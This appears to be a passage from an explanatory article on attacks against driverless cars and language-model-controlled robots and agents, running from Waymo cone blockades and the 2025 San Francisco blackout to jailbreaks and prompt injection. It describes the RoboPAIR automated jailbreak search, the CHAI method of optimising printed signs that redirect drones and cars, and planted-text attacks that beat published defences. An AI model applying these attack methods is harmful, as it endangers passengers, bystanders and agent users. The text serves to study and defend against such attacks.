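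More cars burned in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025, during protests against federal immigration raids. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reports five burned cars, and Waymo told Fortune (2025) that at least six had been damaged. Accounts differ on how the cars got there. Gitlin (2025), in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids*, writes that protesters ordered them to the scene, while TIME (2025) describes an attack on a row of parked cars. Waymo told reporters that its cars "happened to be present". If Gitlin is right, the attackers used the booking system to bring the targets to them. 404 Media (2025) reports that Waymo then stopped its cars from driving into the city centre.

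Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, used the booking system that July for a prank, with no demand attached. He and his helpers, 50 people in all, went to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at dusk and each ordered a Waymo at the same moment, but nobody got in. Fortune (2026) reports that the resulting pile-up led the company to disable rides until the next morning, and Bedigan (2025) that the shutdown covered the immediate area. Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers swamp a server with requests.

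Since Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, a man acting alone has stopped his Toyota in front of its cars about 30 times, put cones around them and thrown eggs. He has not explained himself. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, guesses that the man resents the competition, because his car is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a rival taxi service.

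### Stopping too readily and carrying on too long

A simple calculation explains why such acts work. Suppose that a car puts the probability that driving on would cause a crash at p. Let H be the harm of a crash and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)S, or p > S / (S + H).

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever it estimates that the chance of a crash if it keeps going is above about 0.1%. A person can therefore stop the car by raising that estimate just past 0.1%. A phantom obstacle made with a laser exploits the same threshold, but a traffic cone is cheaper and needs no aiming.

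Raising the limit to 1% would make the car harder to stop, but the car would then also drive on in real situations with up to ten times the crash risk it accepted before. Waymo has also had trouble with cars that didn't stop when they should have. Westword reports that the company recalled around 3,800 vehicles in May 2026, after one entered a flooded road, and issued another recall in June, after several drove into motorway construction zones. Cones commonly mark such zones, so a car that responded less to cones would be harder to trap but more likely to drive into roadworks.

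The calculation also treats S, the harm from a stop, as fixed, although it depends on where the car is and how many others have stopped. One taxi waiting at the kerb delays its passenger, while fifty stopped in one street block each other and everyone else.

A stop can also endanger the passenger. In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson was in the front seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car, while the attackers shattered the windscreen. A human driver would probably have driven off. A fallback controller that can only stop the car would not have helped him. By contrast, a passenger who sat through an egging in Denver said he felt safe inside.

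### The power failure of December 2025

A blackout, not an attack, caused the largest disruption of a driverless fleet so far. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. The first complaint about a stalled Waymo came moments after the blackout began, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025).

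The cars treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told the city's supervisors that the cars had few problems in the early hours of the blackout. As it continued into the evening, the cars met more dark signals and sent more requests, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The remote workers fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

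A small rise in demand can turn a queue like this from harmless to serious. Ground News' *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall*, a digest of other outlets' reports, puts the staff at Waymo's call centre in the Philippines at about 70. If 70 workers each need one minute per request, they can answer 70 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits when 60 requests arrive each minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a worker.

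Slow connections make this worse. The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). If a poor connection doubled the time per request, the same 70 workers could answer only 35 a minute, and the 60 requests a minute they could previously handle would create a backlog that grew by 25 every minute. The stalled cars also blocked one another, so answering one car's request did not always free it. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argues that operators may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

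Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

Waymo at first treated the number of stalled cars as confidential. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. One car can stop several times, so this is not a count of disabled cars, though some accounts report it as more than 1,500 of them. Waymo also points out that the data can't show whether each car needed help.

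The effect on emergency services is even less clear. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand during the peak of the outage. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and said the city's records could not give a complete account.

### What an attacker could learn from it

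No attacker is known to have tried to reproduce that day, so what an attacker could learn from it is an inference. The cars in a fleet share traffic signals, phone networks and remote staff, and losing any of these puts many cars in difficulty at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The blackout combined three such failures. Dark signals made the cars send more questions to remote staff, weak networks slowed the answers, and a limited staff had to deal with both problems. An attacker who could cause a blackout could therefore stall many cars without breaking into any of them. However, causing a blackout is much harder than stopping a car with a traffic cone, and it would do far more harm to a city than stalling its taxis.

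Overloading the remote staff with cones alone would be hard. The four people in San Francisco reached three cars in 70 minutes. At that pace, a campaign would need more than 200 such groups to add ten requests a minute. The greater risk is obstruction when the staff are already busy, because even a few extra requests then lengthen the queue.

Walz's stunt suggests an easier form of attack, in which the company's own response causes most of the disruption. Fifty people briefly blocked one street, and Waymo responded by suspending service throughout the area until morning.

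### What companies and cities have done

Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to staff. It said that it had designed these checks for the early days of the service, and that an update would give cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This costs less than paying staff to wait for a rare emergency, but it removes a human check from some decisions. Waymo also has to protect the outage notices, since a false one could make cars drive less cautiously than they should. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University has called for rules on how companies use remote assistance.

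The update did not solve the wider problem of cars stopping in large numbers. By the end of the fireworks show on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars had stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes and were blocking key streets, according to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie to the state. He asked for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach to major events. Waymo replied that it had served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches successfully. The July stoppages don't show that the December repair failed, because they were caused by crowds and congestion, not dark signals.

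Closing an area, as Waymo did after the prank and the Los Angeles fires, is quick and keeps more cars from arriving. A less drastic measure would be to limit how many cars can head for one short street at a time. This would have stopped most of Walz's 50 cars while keeping the service running in the rest of the neighbourhood. However, it would also delay customers when many request cars at once, such as after a concert, and it would make no difference to the man in Denver, who traps one car at a time.

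According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, city officials and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on emergency workers to move its stopped cars. Officials said that removing the cars was not the city's job. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles. Giving local staff an easier way to move a car would clear roads faster, but the car must be able to distinguish them from thieves and vandals.

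Prosecution works best when there is damage and a recording. In 2024 San Francisco prosecutors charged one man with 17 counts of vandalism. The Waymo cars' cameras had captured each incident, according to the San Francisco District Attorney (2024). Another man faced charges in 2025 over four incidents. In the first, he dived on to a car's bonnet and put a cone on its sensors, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025).

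In Denver, cleaning up after about 30 egg attacks cost Waymo roughly $2,000, or less than $70 each. Prosecutors at first saw no damage and therefore no crime. They later began collecting evidence of possible damage and working with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the attacker. In early December it was still unclear whether the police could charge him, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. A law that measures harm by repair costs is poorly suited to attacks that only delay a car.

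### Dissent or vandalism

Safe Street Rebel's members saw the cones as a way to be heard. One told KSL TV (*San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*) that regulators should listen to "the people who are actually affected". They had some grounds for feeling ignored, since a state commission made the decision, over the objections of San Francisco's emergency services, according to Automotive Dive. A cone does no damage, and anyone can lift it off.

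Waymo called the protest vandalism. Cruise replied that its cars gave free rides to late-night workers and carried meals to people short of food. The emergency services shared the protesters' complaint about cars that stop in the road, but that complaint also counts against using cones, because a car stopped by a cone can block a fire engine too. The case for legitimate protest is therefore strongest when the car is empty and other traffic can get past. It doesn't extend to throwing a firework into a car in a crowded street or attacking one with a passenger inside.

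Some obstruction has a more ordinary cause. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a San Francisco resident whose dead-end street kept filling with Waymos. After official complaints apparently failed, the resident blocked the entrance with cones and put up a sign to ask human drivers to replace them after passing. A prompt response to the complaints would probably have prevented the blockade.

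## From 2024: robots and software agents run by language models

Engineers can't write a rule for every roadblock, blackout or crowd a machine may meet, so many now hope language models can handle the cases their rules don't cover. These models learn from huge amounts of text, and often images too, so they can respond sensibly to scenes nobody planned for. But because they can follow written instructions, an attacker can give them instructions too.

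### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The developer's standing rules, the user's request and whatever the machine has read or seen all go into one sequence. From that sequence the model calculates how likely each possible next token is:

P( next token | rules, request, observations ).

Markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to give the rules more weight than text such as a web page, but this is only a learned tendency. The kernel on the HACMS helicopter refused any action the camera software had no permission to take. A language model has no such check inside it, and any token can influence the ones that follow.

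*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Neither rewording the prompts nor training the models further produced a model that separated them reliably and was still useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself. Each token enters a model as a list of numbers, and ASIDE rotates that list for data tokens, so the same word has a different form in an instruction than in a document. The model still has to learn to treat the two forms differently.

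Complete separation would also keep a software agent from doing its job. If someone asks it to book the cheapest hotel on a page, the text of that page has to affect what the agent does.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to exploit this weakness. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to break rules that its designer set. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text that makes the model act against the user's wishes. A jailbreaker has to be able to give the machine orders, but a prompt injection only requires leaving text where the machine will read it.

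### Jailbroken robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presented RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. It uses three language models besides the robot's own. The first writes a prompt, which the robot's model answers. The second scores how harmful the answer is, and the third scores whether the robot could carry it out with its functions. The first model then uses the scores to write another prompt, for up to ten rounds. An earlier program for chatbots lacked the third model and often produced commands the robot didn't have.

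The team tested three systems with different levels of access. They had full access to Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, including its weights. For the Jackal, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, they knew the design but couldn't alter the lower-level controls. The third system, Unitree's Go2 robot dog, was a commercial product that passed spoken requests to GPT-3.5, and the team could reach it only by voice. By asking repeatedly, they got the robot to repeat its hidden instructions, then used these to prepare their prompts on a computer.

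Each system faced seven harmful tasks, five times each.

| System | Plain request | Same request with the purpose left out | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The middle column explains much of the result. After the Go2 refused to deliver a bomb, the team told it to walk forward one metre and sit down, and it did. That command is harmless unless the robot is carrying a bomb, so a model that checks only the wording can't be expected to refuse it. Robey and colleagues conclude that the safety of a robot's action depends on the robot's surroundings, which is usually not true of a chatbot's answer. More worryingly, they could also get the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance.

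The perfect scores need some qualification. Dolphins only wrote driving plans for short video clips and didn't move a vehicle. The models are also long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current one would refuse. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, says that jailbreaking methods of this kind need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target, though leaving the purpose out of a request needed neither. Anyone who can give a robot dog orders by voice may also be able to do the same harm with its ordinary remote control. That last limitation doesn't apply to prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to be the operator.

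### A printed sign that gives orders

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injection through a robot's camera. Their attacker puts up a sign and has no access to the vehicle or its software, but knows the vehicle's task and its model's standing instructions, and can query a copy of the model beforehand. The sign carries words that people can also read, unlike the adversarial patterns that mislead image classifiers.

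A sign with an obvious order often fails. In one example, a driving model saw a sign saying "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, and it correctly stopped. When the team kept the word and changed the colours, the model told the car to go. CHAI therefore searches for the wording and the appearance together:

1. A language model receives a description of the task, the vehicle's standing instructions and the attacker's goal, and proposes a short phrase.
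2. The program pastes the phrase into several pictures of the scene in plain, high-contrast colours, and records how often the vehicle's model gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. The language model sees these scores and proposes another phrase, until there is a list of about ten.
4. The program then tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and, in most of the tests, background colour. It starts at random, keeps the combinations that work best, and draws more of its next guesses from similar ones.

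In symbols, if π stands for the phrase and colours, g(Iᵢ, π) for picture i with the sign added, p for the vehicle's instructions and f for its model, the program looks for the π that makes

f( p, g(Iᵢ, π) ) = the attacker's chosen answer

in as many pictures as possible. Using several pictures matters because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see. When the team optimised a sign for each picture of a rooftop separately, it worked on 84% of those pictures but only 48% of new ones. The general sign worked on about 73% and 71%.

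The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, publicly available InternVL2.5. In the first test, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the second, a driving program called DriveLM had to choose what a car should do next. In the third, a tracking program for drones called CloudTrack had to find a police car while the attacker labelled a different car as a police car. In the fourth, a small robot vehicle had to stop for another robot in front of it. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted, first without a sign and then with one. For the first three rows, the team used pictures that it had not used to design the signs.

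| Test | Setting | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | Simulated pictures | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Driving | Real street photographs, sign added digitally | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
| Finding a police car | Simulated pictures | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | Real vehicle, printed sign | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| Small vehicle, sign to one side | Real vehicle, printed sign | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

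InternVL2.5 made the attacker's choice in a third of the driving pictures even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a top success rate of 95.5% for the police-car test, but the highest rate in the main results is 92.5%.

In another simulation, a drone flew towards the two roofs while its view kept changing. Without a sign, it always landed on the safer one. A sign saying the other roof was safe diverted it in 92% of flights.

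The wording mattered more than the colours. A badly chosen phrase in the best colours worked on GPT-4o in 6% of the rooftop pictures. The best phrase in black and white worked in about 26%, and the full method worked in 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by read.

GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In the small-vehicle test, one answer described the obstacle and the risk of a collision if the vehicle moved forward, but cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. Better perception would not have helped, and may even make things worse. Burbano and colleagues think that the signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5 because GPT-4o is better at reading text.

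### How close these models are to real vehicles

None of these tests used a production car or a commercial drone. The small vehicle was a research robot in a corridor, and the team scored the model's answers to photographs from its camera, so the percentages seem to count wrong commands rather than collisions. Both models were general-purpose, with no special training for driving. Burbano and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that some commercial controllers let owners run such models on a drone. One company has also sold a robot, the Go2, that sends its commands through such a model. Training a model for driving would probably improve its driving, but wouldn't by itself make it ignore a hostile sign. The team left that question to later work.

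How the model is connected to the controls matters at least as much as which model it is. In these tests the model alone made the decision, so the CHAI figures are best read as the failure rate of one component without a backup. If a vehicle has separate software that brakes for anything in its path, a wrong answer from the model can't drive the vehicle into an obstacle, but could still send it down the wrong road.

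### Agents that read mail, files and web pages

Software agents have the same weakness, and far more people already use them. An agent sends the user's request to a language model, which calls a tool, such as one that opens an email. The agent adds the tool's output to the same text as the request, and the model decides on the next step. Anyone who can get an email, a comment or a web page into that text can try to give the model orders.

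In July 2025 a researcher showed that instructions hidden in an email could make Google's Gemini put a false security alert into its summary of the message (IT Brew, *In summary*, 2025). He had submitted the trick to a programme that pays for reports of flaws, so this was a demonstration rather than an attack on real users. An attacker would not need access to the victim's account and would only have to send them an email.

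The security company Gray Swan, with government institutes and several AI developers, ran a large public competition that measured how often such attacks succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its reply to the user contained no sign of it. Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

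These rates are per attempt, and a real attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 320 attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. Opus 4.5 faced about that many attempts per scenario on average, and participants defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. That is far above the 0.5% rate per attempt but well below 80%, so its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios.

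Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

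The organisers kept running the competition through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In Anthropic's own browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed far more often against text planted in material that an agent reads (3.77%) than against attacks typed directly into the chat (about 0.05%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

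In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that low attack success rates partly reflect the attackers' limits. They had 16 AI agents search for planted text that worked, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the seven models tested, resisting the attacks in 66 of 100 scenarios, while the other six resisted in between 1 and 10. With a limit of 150 tries, Argon resisted in 97 to 100% of scenarios when weaker models attacked it, but in 87% when a copy of itself did.

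The planted instructions were only for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's pulse during a tutoring booking. This was meant to isolate whether a model treats planted text as an order, because a model that does so may still refuse to delete files if deletion looks dangerous. The use of harmless actions also makes the results a poor estimate of real damage. The Gemini models ran without the external filters that Google adds to its products. In a smaller test with those filters on, the same type of attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

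### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers have tried to make models ignore planted text by training them on examples of it, marking or repeating the user's request so that it stands out, and running a second model as a filter. Some defences instead give the model a secret test task and treat the text as hostile if it disrupts that task.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences of these kinds, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of them. The team's attackers could see how each defence responded and kept changing their text. They used automated searches, a model trained by trial and error, and a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. For two methods of emphasising the user's request, the failure rate rose from as little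 as 1% on a fixed list of attacks to more than 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three filters failed more than 90% of the time and a fourth failed 71% of the time.

Many of the successful texts didn't look hostile. In one, the attacker told the agent that company policy required it to delete a temporary file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A filter that blocked every sentence like that would also block a lot of ordinary office mail. Another defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless task and checks whether it still makes the same tool calls. Attackers who knew about this check wrote text that caused no harmful tool calls during the second run, and they succeeded 95% of the time.

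Human attackers still outperform automated search. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

The test covered the defences available at the time. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training gave image classifiers real protection only when the training kept generating new attacks, and OpenAI has since trained a language model, GPT-5.6, this way on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the attacking model OpenAI used, which improves by playing against defending models. The attacking model has so far trained less in settings that combine text with images, where a robot would need the protection. The Go program KataGo also gives reason for caution, because it still lost to new attackers after learning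 to beat every one it had faced.

Companies also combine training with other safeguards, which reduce successful attacks but do not eliminate them. Anthropic reports that these safeguards cut the success rate of its own browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. VentureBeat reports a drop from 7.03% to 2.09% for single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment.

A check outside the model can do better if the thing to protect is simple. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models secrets to keep and tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a known secret in a reply is much easier to recognise than a harmful action among thousands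 of legitimate ones.

### A plan that planted text cannot change

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors proposed in 2025, limits what can happen if planted text fools a model. Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to the address in Anna's latest email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find Anna's latest email, take the address from it, open the notes, send them to that address.
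2. Ordinary software runs this program line by line. The planning model never sees the email, so the email can't add a line. If it contains an order to delete files, nothing happens, because no line of the program deletes anything.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the address, a second model reads the text and returns only that value. This model has no tools.
4. The software labels each value with its origin, and the label carries over to anything calculated from that value.
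5. Before every tool call, the software compares the labels with a written policy. The policy might say that confidential notes may go only to addresses in the user's own contacts. If a call breaks the policy, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The last two steps are necessary because an attacker can still change the data. A forged email could make the second model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the notes there as planned. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks, which plant false data instead of orders. They succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 25.0% with the fixed plan alone. Adding labels and policies lowered the rate only to 23.1% in the normal mode, but to zero in a strict mode. The strict mode also tracks indirect influence, as when a program sends a file only if an email says "urgent",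 so that the email affects the action without supplying any of the data. The result depends on complete and precise policies, which, according to the study, are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

Securing agents this way can make them slower and less able to complete tasks. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The loss may be much larger with other models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another restricted design, DRIFT, with five smaller models. Completion rates ranged from 26.3% to 66.7% across the combinations, while the success rate of attacks stayed below 10%. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or changes to the prompt.

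Some of the design's drawbacks arise because the planner works without seeing any tool output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, explains that the planner has to write code for handling that output in advance, so someone must first document the format of every output, though only once. A request such as "do what Anna asks in her email" is a harder problem, because the plan then depends on untrusted text from the start. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also notes that the planner writes its plans in a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about how information flows.

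CaMeL wasn't among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated, and there is little evidence on how such designs hold up against adaptive attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested one design that restricts an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate didn't rise when the attacker adapted (it was 4.2% before and 2.6% after). These results are preliminary, come from a very small sample and haven't been peer reviewed, and the test hasn't yet covered CaMeL. There is still good reason to expect such designs to last longer than filters, because a cleverly worded email that changes what the model does can't change a rule enforced outside the model.

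### Road signs written by strangers

An office agent can trust its user and treat every email only as data. A car takes its destination from its passenger, but it must also obey stop signs, diversions and speed limits written by strangers. A policy that stopped any text seen by the camera from affecting the steering or brakes would protect the car from CHAI, but the car would then ignore signs diverting it around roadworks.

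Burbano and colleagues reject two simple answers for this reason. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction works in a household, where the machine can know everyone who may give it orders, but not on a public street or in a disaster area. Making the model ignore text would remove much of the reason for using it, and driverless cars already have trouble with road workers' hand-held signs. The researchers conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation.

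That judgement doesn't have to come entirely from the model that read the sign. A designer can let signs make the vehicle more careful but never less. Suppose that other sensors measure a clear distance d ahead and the car can brake at b. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance is √(2bd), so the software could set

speed ≤ min( limit on the sign, limit on the map, √(2bd) ).

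With b = 5 metres per second squared and 10 metres of clear road, the last term is 10 metres per second. It falls to zero as the car reaches an obstacle, and no sign can raise it. This rule would have stopped the small vehicle in the CHAI test, whatever the model answered. A similar rule could limit the drone's model to roofs that a separate check had found free of people and obstacles. The separate checks must not rely on the model that read the sign, and an attacker who can also spoof the distance sensors could still defeat them.

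The rule leaves anyone free to stop or slow the car with a forged sign, much as people already do with traffic cones. It also doesn't help when acting on false text isn't physically dangerous, as when a drone follows the wrong car because of a label on its roof. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, finds that methods which look for planted instructions don't work against false information, and suggests checking the text against trusted sources. A police drone could look up the location of the force's cars in the force's own system. A driverless taxi could compare a diversion with the city's list of roadworks and, if they don't match, take a route that avoids the street. But the most important signs are often the newest, such as a handwritten warning about a collapsed bridge, and no trusted source will list the collapse yet. The car should stop for that sign even though it can't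 tell who wrote it.
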